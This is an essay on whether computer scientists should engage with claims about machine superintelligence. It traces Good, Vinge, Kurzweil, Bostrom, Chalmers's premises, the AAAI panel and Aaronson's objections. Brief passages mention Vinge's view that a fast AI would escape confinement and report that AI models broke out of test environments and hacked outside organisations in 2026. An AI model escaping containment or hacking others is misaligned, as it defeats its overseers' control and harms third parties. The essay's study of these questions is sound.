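# Whether computer scientists should engage with speculative claims about machine superintelligence

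## What the claims are and what engaging with them means

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have claimed that machines will surpass human intelligence and then design still better machines, faster than people can follow. Computer scientists disagree about whether such claims deserve their time. Some think the profession should study them, or at least answer them, while others think serious researchers have more important work to do. The dispute concerns professional conduct as well as the future of machines, so a researcher can doubt that a superintelligent machine will ever exist and still want colleagues to reply to the people who expect one.

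The claims are speculative in that they concern systems that do not yet exist. Current evidence can support or weaken them but cannot settle them.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes "far" to mean at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

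Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Some definitions are more demanding than others, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different machines in mind. Chalmers asks only for the intelligence of an average human, whereas the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks at which a machine would have to match or beat the best human experts. The tasks, some of which are listed in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026), include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

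Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability that some writers expect to follow. Self-improvement can happen without an explosion if each round of research improves the systems less than the round before.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. It refers to a point after which technical change is too fast or too strange for people to foresee, though many writers use it for an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the risks of AI, sorted its users into three schools. The first holds that technology accelerates along smooth curves, so people can forecast when new inventions will arrive. The second holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do, so the future after such minds arrive is unpredictable. The third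 holds that smarter minds will build still smarter minds in a runaway loop. In their strong forms, these views contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 assumes that smarter machines will not speed up the trend and that people can foresee what happens after those machines arrive.

### Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural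 circuitry. He welcomed the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and science fiction author, described more routes to superhuman intelligence than Good had. It might come from a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a close link between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge was much less hopeful than Good about controlling it. He argued that commercial and military competition would defeat any ban, and that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out of confinement.

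In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil attributed the Singularity to the acceleration of technology in general, of which machine intelligence is one part. He defined the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and called it "neither utopian nor dystopian". He predicted that people would merge with their machines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* (2005), he expected the Singularity around 2045.

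The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to Good's narrower subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and asked how fast machine intelligence would rise and whether anyone could control the result. He called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and he thought it highly likely that one or the other would occur. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea, describes one of Bostrom's models in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom's case for starting safety research did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, since he thought the problem was hard enough to justify work decades ahead.

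### Good's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. His version has three steps: human-level AI will exist, then AI above the human level, then superintelligence. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", meaning provided nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. With those conditions included, the argument runs as follows.

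1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as themselves. (A claim about computing, and about the brain.)
2. They will be able to improve the method that produced it, and so obtain a machine more intelligent than any human. (Computing.)
3. A more intelligent machine is a better designer of machines, by enough that each generation can produce a comparable gain in the next. (Computing, though much of the evidence comes from the economics of research.)
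4. The ability to design machines goes along with other abilities that matter, such as science or strategy. (Computing and psychology.)
5. Nothing interrupts the sequence. Money and energy hold out, no war or ban intervenes, and the designers want to continue. (Economics, politics and motives.)
6. Therefore machines far more intelligent than people will exist.

Two main arguments support Premise 1. The first is that if the brain is a machine, people can in principle imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how the AI is built. Chalmers points out that a perfect copy of a brain would not become smarter through better copying, whereas a learning algorithm can usually be improved.

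The argument depends most on premise 3, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, because recursive self-improvement does not lead to superintelligence if the gains shrink quickly enough. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 22 percent.

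The argument also seems to assume that intelligence is one measurable thing, which many researchers deny. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need this assumption. It needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and others people care about. He leaves the link as an open research question.

Computer scientists know a good deal about premises 1 to 3 but have no special authority over premise 5, that nothing interrupts the sequence. Yet Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle lies there, because people or machines may decline to take the next step. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. This is a judgement about how states behave. Forethought's *Three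 types of intelligence explosion* makes a similar division between the loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, improving chip technology, and expanding chip production, which requires building factories and has the longest delays. The more a forecast depends on expanding chip production, the more it requires knowledge of industry.

Good's conclusion also had a condition about values. He wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this proviso, but Chalmers ends his quotation just before it. Good had raised the point earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines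 the aim of serving human beings. This raises a technical question, whether engineers can give a machine an aim, and a question of values, which aim it should have.

### Possible, near, sudden, dangerous

The argument concludes only that superintelligence will come at some time. Public discussion tends to combine this with other claims, so that a person who accepts one seems to have accepted them all. Four claims need to be kept separate: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, that it would come suddenly, and that it would be dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who took the prospect seriously, already separated some of these. In their account, human-level AI may come this century, an intelligence explosion may follow it, and the consequences are a further question.

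Chalmers accepted that superintelligence was possible but doubted that it was near. In 2010 he gave human-level AI better than even odds before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) took this timetable to mean that superintelligence, even if likely eventually, would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that explosive growth would follow. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. He also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. A famous model published in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

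Kurzweil thinks superintelligence is near and that change will be very fast, but he does not expect catastrophe. In 1965, Good expected an intelligence explosion within decades and thought humanity needed it, provided the machine was docile. Alan Turing described a danger that requires neither an explosion nor a loss of control. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 warning that people would "feel greatly humbled" by machines that outthought them, even if they could still switch the machines off. Most current writers use "danger" to mean something graver, an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

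Someone who gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together only about a 24 percent chance. A computer scientist who says "I don't believe in superintelligence" may therefore doubt that all four are true while thinking each one more likely than not, given the ones before it.

### Four kinds of engagement

Engaging with the claims can mean judging them in public, correcting errors about them, researching them, or changing one's own work or advocacy because of them.

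The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main scientific society for AI, convened a panel on the field's long-term future that gave one example of public judgement. In its 2012 report, which Thorstad quotes, the panel regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" at the cost of other opportunities and challenges. Wilks, himself a computer scientist, gave his judgement in a public lecture.

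Correcting an error can require less. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and Elon Musk cited such incidents as signs of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the engineers had simply failed to isolate the systems properly. A person can make or dispute that correction without an opinion on whether superintelligence is possible.

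Research on the claims includes analyses of the argument, such as Chalmers's, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" of 2003, a theoretical design for a program that improves itself. Chalmers, who cites the design, noted in 2010 that nobody had yet implemented it.

Engaging with the claims can also mean changing one's work, as Vinge proposed to his colleagues. He thought that links between people and computers might lead to superhuman intelligence, so he listed projects that computer science departments could take up, including chess tournaments for teams that combine human players and programs. Outside the profession, some donors have changed what they fund. Thorstad traces a large shift in philanthropic giving, from causes such as global health towards preventing an AI catastrophe, partly to the singularity hypothesis.

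The question of whether computer scientists should engage therefore has no single answer. Someone who finds the claims baseless has a reason to correct them, especially if they are influential, but no reason to change what a laboratory researches. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible but a century away might support a little theoretical research and no campaigning. Someone who thinks it is near and dangerous, but sees no useful experiment to run, has reason to speak publicly but not to start a research programme.

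Sceptics who say the claims are too foolish to engage with have trouble holding that position once they give reasons in print, because giving reasons is a form of engagement. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba attacks AI speculation as vague and sometimes harmful. He objects, among other things, that Bostrom describes what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how it would come to exist. To make that objection, he had to read Bostrom's argument and look for the missing step, which is fairly demanding engagement. Sceptics can avoid engaging by staying silent, or by advising colleagues to work on something else only because it matters more, but if they give that advice because they think the claims are false, they have publicly judged the claims.

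### AI researchers and other computer scientists

Most computer scientists do not work on AI. They study networks, security, hardware, algorithms, databases or the way people use machines, and many of them are informed outsiders on the methods behind current AI systems. Parts of the argument are still within their expertise. A specialist in algorithms will recognise a point Thorstad makes against explosive growth: if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Chip designers know how much effort it has taken to keep hardware improving. Vinge's claim that nobody could confine a fast-thinking machine is partly a claim about computer security. Crowcroft was speaking within his field when he criticised the isolation of the test environments, but not when he added that AGI was still "a long, long way off".

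For decades, computer scientists could treat Good's loop as a thought experiment. That is harder in 2026, because AI laboratories report that their systems now do part of their AI research. Crowcroft dismisses talk of a singularity as hype, yet he accepts that the point at which AI improves mainly by writing and optimising its own code is "slowly arriving". He sees this as nothing fundamentally new, because people have always used tools to make better tools, and programmers have done so since the first compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. Good would have seen it as the start of his loop. The two readings lead to different predictions about what the next few years of research will produce, and most of the people who build and measure these tools are computer scientists.

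## Why the field kept its distance

By early 2016 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all warned the public about superintelligent machines, while AI researchers had said much less. Vincent Conitzer (2016), an AI researcher at Duke University, asked in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* whether his colleagues did not care about the future of humanity. He thought the history of the discipline explained why they had said less.

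### From large promises to narrow problems

AI research grew quickly in the 1950s. Early programs did things that few people had expected of computers, and researchers made extravagant promises based on them. But methods that worked on small, artificial examples did not scale up to real problems, and programs coped badly with messy, ambiguous real-world situations. The field's reputation among academics suffered and funders cut their support, a slump that researchers call an "AI winter". After a recovery, the same thing happened again.

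In response, many researchers in machine learning, in which computers learn from data how to make predictions and decisions, no longer wanted to be called AI researchers. Others kept the name but turned to narrower problems, such as the automated planning and scheduling that astronomers have used for the Hubble Space Telescope. They did this partly for the sake of their reputations, but also because the narrow problems seemed to be real obstacles to AI and solving them often had some immediate benefit.

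Teaching and publishing also favored technical work over philosophical questions. Introductory courses, including Conitzer's own, spend a little time on puzzles such as John Searle's Chinese Room, which asks whether someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook understands the language. Students then move on to writing interesting programs, such as one that plays Connect Four. At conferences, researchers mostly present technical advances, such as a better algorithm for an established problem, because they expect to make progress there and win their peers' respect. Conitzer says they do this whether or not they think the philosophical problems are important. He describes a profession determined to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype or seemed to lie outside science, and superintelligence appeared to fit both descriptions.

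Concerns about money and publicity added to the field's reluctance. In the same month as the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), someone at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of the AI research budget to go to studying AI's effects on society. Funding was already tight, and Conitzer did not expect researchers to welcome people who wanted to divert some of it. Many researchers were also tired of seeing pictures from *The Terminator* beside so many newspaper articles on their work.

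### Whether the explanation is also a justification

This history explains why a researcher might stay silent, but it does not show that silence was right. Someone who avoids the subject of superintelligence for fear of looking foolish would do so whether the claims about it were true or false, so their avoidance is not evidence either way.

The same point limits what outsiders can infer from the silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 researchers who reject the claims say nothing because they have other work to do, and that 80 of every 100 who take the claims seriously say nothing because they fear for their reputations. A researcher's silence should then raise the odds that she rejects the claims by only an eighth (90 divided by 80). Without that fear, perhaps only 30 of every 100 in the second group would stay silent, and silence would triple the odds. So the stronger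 the stigma, the less anyone can learn from the field's silence about what researchers think. The silence is also not evidence that they privately agreed with Bostrom.

However, some of the considerations in Conitzer's article are reasons for doubt as well as motives for keeping a distance. The field's failed promises are a reason to doubt forecasts that superintelligence is near, though they hardly bear on whether it is possible. The field has also made a large mistake in the other direction. Most AI and machine learning researchers dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the technique behind the field's main advances in the 2010s, until the few who persisted with it began to get impressive results.

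Researchers also believed that AI still lacked several necessary components. They had seen a machine beat the human champion at chess with special-purpose techniques that helped little with anything else, and concluded that the hard problems must lie elsewhere. Unlike a fear of embarrassment, this is a judgement about the technology that critics can check against later results.

Even a sound judgement of this kind does not justify complete silence. A researcher who reaches it may have good reason to work on something else, but she also has something to tell the public. Conitzer similarly thought that researchers ought to join the debate about AI's effects on society, because it would otherwise go on without them and be less informed.

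### Hofstadter's symposium, 2000

Some computer scientists had debated the claims in public long before Conitzer wrote. On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Stanford's computer science department was among the sponsors. The year before, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University had each published a book predicting that computers would overtake people in the coming century. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (2000) forwarded the symposium announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The organisers insisted that the books were "not the works of crackpots", though they called the scenarios surrealistic and often shocking, and they told readers to interpret the April Fools' Day date as they wished.

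The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Sun Microsystems' chief scientist Bill Joy, and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to problems by variation and selection. The panel also included Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, the radio astronomer Frank Drake, and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's report, estimates the overflow crowd at 700 to 800.

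One speaker, Kurzweil, expected faster processors and scans of the human brain to produce intelligent machines. Another, Holland, objected that software had not improved nearly as fast as hardware. He thought machine intelligence would come eventually, but not by 2100. According to an attendee's account, Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, he also said that predictions 30 years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them.

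Koza tried to quantify the difficulty. He assumed that the brain has about 10^12 connections, each able to process information in about a millisecond, so one second of brain activity equals about 10^15 operations. According to the notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), his evolved programs began to rival human performance only when he gave them one to three of these "brain-seconds" of computing. Joy, who feared engineered germs and self-replicating machines, wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous technologies. Merkle and Moravec replied that this would not work.

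Nobody on the panel argued that intelligent machines were impossible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because he had invited no serious naysayers, in particular nobody who thought that intelligence requires a biological brain. The panelists therefore took the possibility of superintelligence for granted and argued about whether it was near and whether it was dangerous. An audience could learn from this how believers differ among themselves, but not how many computer scientists were believers.

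One critic was Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that he declared none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true. He did not expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. His objection was economic, so even he left open whether such machines were possible.

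The symposium shows that no professional rule kept computer scientists away from the subject. A leading department lent its name, and well-known researchers argued in front of a packed hall. Still, Kelly notes in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that "the question was serious", a point few people would feel the need to make about an established topic such as databases.

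Hofstadter shared the distaste that kept others away. In an interview excerpted in *Have you for example asked Douglas Hofstadter why he isn’t doing everything*, he calls the books of Kurzweil and Moravec "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas", hard to separate because the writers are intelligent. When asked why he had left the singularity out of one of his own books, he answered, "Frankly, because it sort of disgusts me". He still kept returning to the subject, because he thought the good ideas should be sorted from the bad. Blog notes on one of his later talks, Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, record his concern that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them.

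Hofstadter spoke at Stanford again in May 2006, at a public meeting called the Singularity Summit. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, also spoke. According to Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by a member of the audience, Thrun said little about the singularity and mostly described Stanley, the self-driving car with which his laboratory had won a US defence agency's robot race in 2005. The blogger valued this as a picture of what AI could actually do, and thought Hofstadter's best point was that the singularity needed much more rigorous discussion. Thrun's decision to talk about a working machine at an event devoted to the far future fits the habit that Conitzer describes.

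Some of his colleagues were more willing to comment. A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Ben Kuipers had written *What about the Singularity?* under the initials BJK (2006). He wrote that people in 2050 might laugh at the idea, as people now laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, though he ended with "But perhaps not."

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

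In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and promised to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

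The panel divided its work among three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI and the possible loss of control. David Waltz's subgroup took up ethics and law, including who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw. Milind Tambe led a subgroup that AAAI lists as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". In the interim report, the corresponding subgroup covers "shorter-term challenges", and its topics are more immediate, such as privacy and systems that can explain their reasoning.

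The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested that the field tell outsiders that these radical outcomes were unlikely, share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", and draw attention back to shorter-term problems. Members still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence. Horvitz and Selman expected such technical work to improve understanding of how likely these outcomes were.

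The advice to reassure the public fits badly with the request for definitions. If researchers still had to define the term and do technical work before they could judge the likelihood well, it is hard to see how they could already assure the public that it was low. The panel could be defended on the grounds that people can reasonably doubt a vague claim until somebody makes it precise, but that supports only the message that nobody had yet made a good case for an intelligence explosion. Calling one unlikely is a stronger claim that needs an argument, and Horvitz and Selman offer very little of one. The nearest they come is to observe that progress in AI had been fairly smooth and that AI scientists themselves found its pace somewhat disappointing.

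The panel accepted some speculation about future systems. It recommended research on malicious software that would learn about its victims and act in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack, but they wanted the research to begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Unlike an intelligence explosion, this threat was close to familiar problems in computer security, and the panel could name the fields that would work on it, such as cryptography and intrusion detection.

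AAAI does not seem to have published the promised rationale. Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel's final report was still to come. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel lists the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a link to a newspaper article, but no final report. Thorstad quotes the panel's complaint about people who dwell on radical outcomes from a 2012 text, but the interim report contains the same wording.

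When a correspondent asked McAllester whether anyone had made progress on sharing the rationale, he replied that many people had supported that wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and he was trying his hardest to bring one about. So McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that proposed reassuring the public, did not share the scientists' "overall comfort", but readers of the interim report would not have known this. Horvitz told an interviewer that there had been a mix of views and that he had mixed feelings himself.

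The reassurance also came too late for the newspapers. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists, among its press coverage, a New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", published on 25 July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report.

The panel also led to a hundred-year programme at Stanford. Horvitz concluded that a single study could not cover all the panel's questions, and in 2014 the university agreed to host a programme that would commission a new study every five years. His outline, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), included the loss of control of AI systems among the topics. In it he asked whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise, and what research would help people understand the concern. He now proposed to study these questions before telling the public the answers,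 though he still hoped that some of the answers would be reassuring and worried that premature fear might slow or stop valuable research.

### Why opinion shifted

Horvitz's co-chair, Bart Selman, looked back on the panel about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, and the panellists found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

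The main cause Selman gives is that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort. For decades researchers had built programs that could plan, search and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Robots could not really see or hear. Even Stanley, in Selman's words, drove around "blind". Once programs could recognise objects and speech, engineers could connect them to existing planning and reasoning methods, which made those methods more useful.

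Selman adds that the core ideas of deep learning date from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. Few people had predicted this, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He also points to data gathered from large numbers of people, from which machines learned something of how humans categorize the world, and to large engineering teams and commercial interest on a scale new to the field. Reddy's doubt that anyone would pay for such machines was therefore already partly out of date.

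Selman listed common sense as a question that was still open, with an example from Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A person who reads that a large ball crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but it was unclear whether a machine could work that out. Selman also saw no consensus on what researchers should do about the approach of human-level AI.

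Selman gives no figures for how many people changed their minds, and his account rests on a co-chair's impression of his colleagues rather than a survey. But his explanation is informative because he attributes the change to experimental results. Good's argument had not improved between 2009 and 2014. If researchers took it more seriously after machines began to see and hear, then their earlier scepticism was partly a judgement about how far away such machines were, and it counts in the profession's favour that they revised that judgement when the evidence changed. Success and commercial money may also have made ambitious talk respectable again, and we cannot separate the two effects from Selman's slides.

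### Bostrom in Phoenix, 2016

The change was far from complete when Bostrom spoke at AAAI's conference in Phoenix in February 2016. Conitzer thought no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. Some researchers complained on social media that the organisers had given Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others urged people to keep an open mind, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas, and he assumed most people shrugged and went back to their research.

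A panel on unemployment followed the talk. Etzioni drew sympathetic laughter by observing that Bostrom had presented no data. AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University compared the talk to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure only by worrying about its abuse. Etzioni and Dietterich had both served on the 2008–09 panel, so at least some prominent sceptics remained unconvinced despite the advances that impressed Selman.

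In Conitzer's account, the laughter is the clearest example of peers enforcing a norm. A doctoral student in the hall would have learned from it what senior people respect. Yet Etzioni quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem, so his joke also contained a fair point about method.

A different kind of embarrassment showed at a workshop during the same conference, where Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, chaired a panel on keeping AI beneficial. He asked the panellists whether, other things being equal, they would want an artificial assistant to be conscious. Nobody took up the question. Conitzer, who was on the panel, thought they might have been uncomfortable about how to approach such questions, more than ignorant of the philosophy. People who agree to discuss how to keep AI beneficial are unlikely to despise the whole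 subject, so their silence probably came from not knowing what a useful answer would look like, more than from stigma.

Conitzer's account of the reaction is one person's, based on what he happened to see and hear. He also had a closer connection to the subject than most of his colleagues, through a research grant from the Future of Life Institute in a programme that Musk had funded with $10 million. He still thought that some worries about the distant future would prove unfounded and that researchers did not yet know how to study superintelligence usefully, but he concluded that the people who know most about AI "cannot be complacent".

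### Whether the stigma persists in 2026

In Conitzer's account, most of the people who warned about superintelligence came from outside AI research, including a philosopher, a physicist and several public figures. By 2026, some of the strongest claims come from people who run AI companies. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, say that the singularity has arrived. A researcher at such a company is unlikely to look foolish for raising a subject that her chief executive discusses in public. She may have other reasons for caution, especially if her views differ from his, but fear of being associated with science fiction can hardly be the main one.

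Open scorn for the claims, such as Crowcroft's, is easy to find in universities. He is answering the heads of companies that sell AI, whereas the AAAI panel in 2009 was answering futurists and science fiction writers. But scorn for a claim is different from stigma against the people who study it. Crowcroft can think Altman is wrong and still respect a colleague who studies the question. Stigma would show in how hiring committees, referees and funders treat people who work on superintelligence, or in how many researchers avoid the topic because they expect to be treated badly. Neither Conitzer nor the AAAI panel measured any of this at the time, and a few public remarks by professors and executives cannot show whether choosing the subject still harms a young academic's career in 2026.

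## Whether there is anything useful to work on yet

A researcher who does not mind looking foolish may still avoid superintelligence because she sees no useful way to start working on it, however important it may be. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has worked mostly on quantum computing, gave an unusually full version of this argument in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

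Aaronson conceded to Kurzweil that the Singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humans survived long enough, but he denied that it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300. He gave five reasons why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about it: easier questions come first, distant goals often prove to be the wrong goals, other people already cover the subject, the Doomsday Argument is a check on optimism, and his own experience of AI research suggested that the field had a very long way to go. All five concern what he should work on. He still thought Kurzweil's claims deserved a reply, and he wrote the post to give one.

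### Easier questions first

Aaronson called this his most important reason and said it was also why he did not spend his life on P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. To understand that problem, suppose someone has 60 very large numbers and wants to divide them into two groups with the same total. Checking a proposed division takes only addition, but finding one that works can be much harder. There are about 6 × 10^17 possible divisions, so a computer checking a billion a second would need about 18 years to try them all, and each extra number would double that time.

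P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If the two classes are the same, a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think they differ, but nobody has proved it.

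Theorists know exactly what would count as an answer to this question but have no idea how to find one. Aaronson wrote that people who repeatedly face this situation learn to look for an easier question that somebody would probably have to answer first anyway. His argument about human-level AI is as follows.

1. Nobody knows how to answer the large question.
2. There are easier questions, also unanswered, on which the large one probably depends.
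3. Work on the easier questions achieves more than a direct attempt on the large one.
4. Therefore a researcher should work on the easier questions.

Premise 1 was hard to dispute in 2008. Premise 2 is less certain for AI than for P versus NP, because nobody has defined human-level AI precisely enough to tell which questions lead towards it. Work on chess, for example, had not brought human-level AI much closer.

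Aaronson's conclusion also isn't enough to justify avoiding work on the safety of superintelligent machines. A commenter called panefsky pointed out that every ambitious goal breaks down into smaller problems, which is no reason to avoid it. Someone who works on the prerequisites of a problem is already working on the problem. Aaronson needed the further claim that nobody could yet say what the prerequisites of safety were.

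Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought that Yudkowsky had partly explained what they were. If people and machines simply maximized utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, engineers would have an exact target, which is to give the machine a function that stands in a certain relation to everybody else's. But Porter conceded that human minds presumably do not divide neatly into a utility function and a problem-solver, so the exact version of the problem applied only to a simplified model of people.

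### Goals that change along the way

Aaronson's doubts about distant goals also rest on a short chain of premises.

1. The further away a goal is, the more people will learn before they reach it.
2. Some of what they learn may show that it was the wrong goal.
3. So the lack of a known objection to a distant goal is weak evidence that the goal is a good one.

He was thinking of the goal of uploading human brains to computers. He did not claim to know what discovery would make that goal look foolish, but he asked whether any forecast about the 21st century made before 1950 did not now seem mostly quaint. He applied the same doubt to quantum computers, his own subject.

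The reasoning works well for people who want to reach the goal, since they may waste their effort, but less well for people who want to avoid a danger, because an invention can do harm even if its inventors later regret wanting it. But people can prepare for the wrong danger. When a commenter asked whether anyone could prepare for the Singularity, Aaronson replied that if it was many centuries off, nobody could know how to prepare, or whether preparing would do more harm than good.

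Aaronson had also guessed in the post, based on his experience of AI research, that human-level AI would take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". Michael Vassar, another commenter, noticed that this conflicts with the idea that distant goals tend to change. If they do, people are unlikely to spend a thousand years advancing steadily towards this one. Vassar could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of continuous progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia of it.

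Aaronson responded by adding to the post that there was an obvious potential for "black swans", unforeseen events that change the whole question. His guess held only if none occurred, which he called far from a safe assumption. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the guess a poor reason for staying away.

### Leaving the subject to others

Aaronson also appealed to comparative advantage, the economists' principle that each person should do the work where her lead over others is largest or her shortfall smallest. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the Singularity, just as a few should arguably worry about asteroid collisions, but he thought their doing so reduced the need for everyone else to work on it.

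1. Given how little anyone knows, there is little worth saying about the Singularity.
2. Other people are already saying it well.
3. A newcomer would therefore add little.
4. The newcomer can contribute more in his own field.

How much a newcomer adds depends partly on how many people already work in the field. Suppose the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, n, so that every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. The next worker then adds ln(n + 1) − ln(n), or about 1/n. That is about 0.02 units of value in a field of 50 people and about 0.00002 in a field of 50,000, a thousand times less.

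Suppose she works in a field of 1,000 people whose value follows the same formula, so she adds 0.001 there. If she is equally good at both subjects, moving to the field of 50 multiplies her contribution by twenty, and moving to the field of 50,000 divides it by fifty. If she is ten times better at her old subject, moving to the field of 50 still doubles her contribution, and moving to a field of 100 leaves it unchanged. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why "others are doing it" is a much weaker reason to stay out of a tiny field than a huge one.

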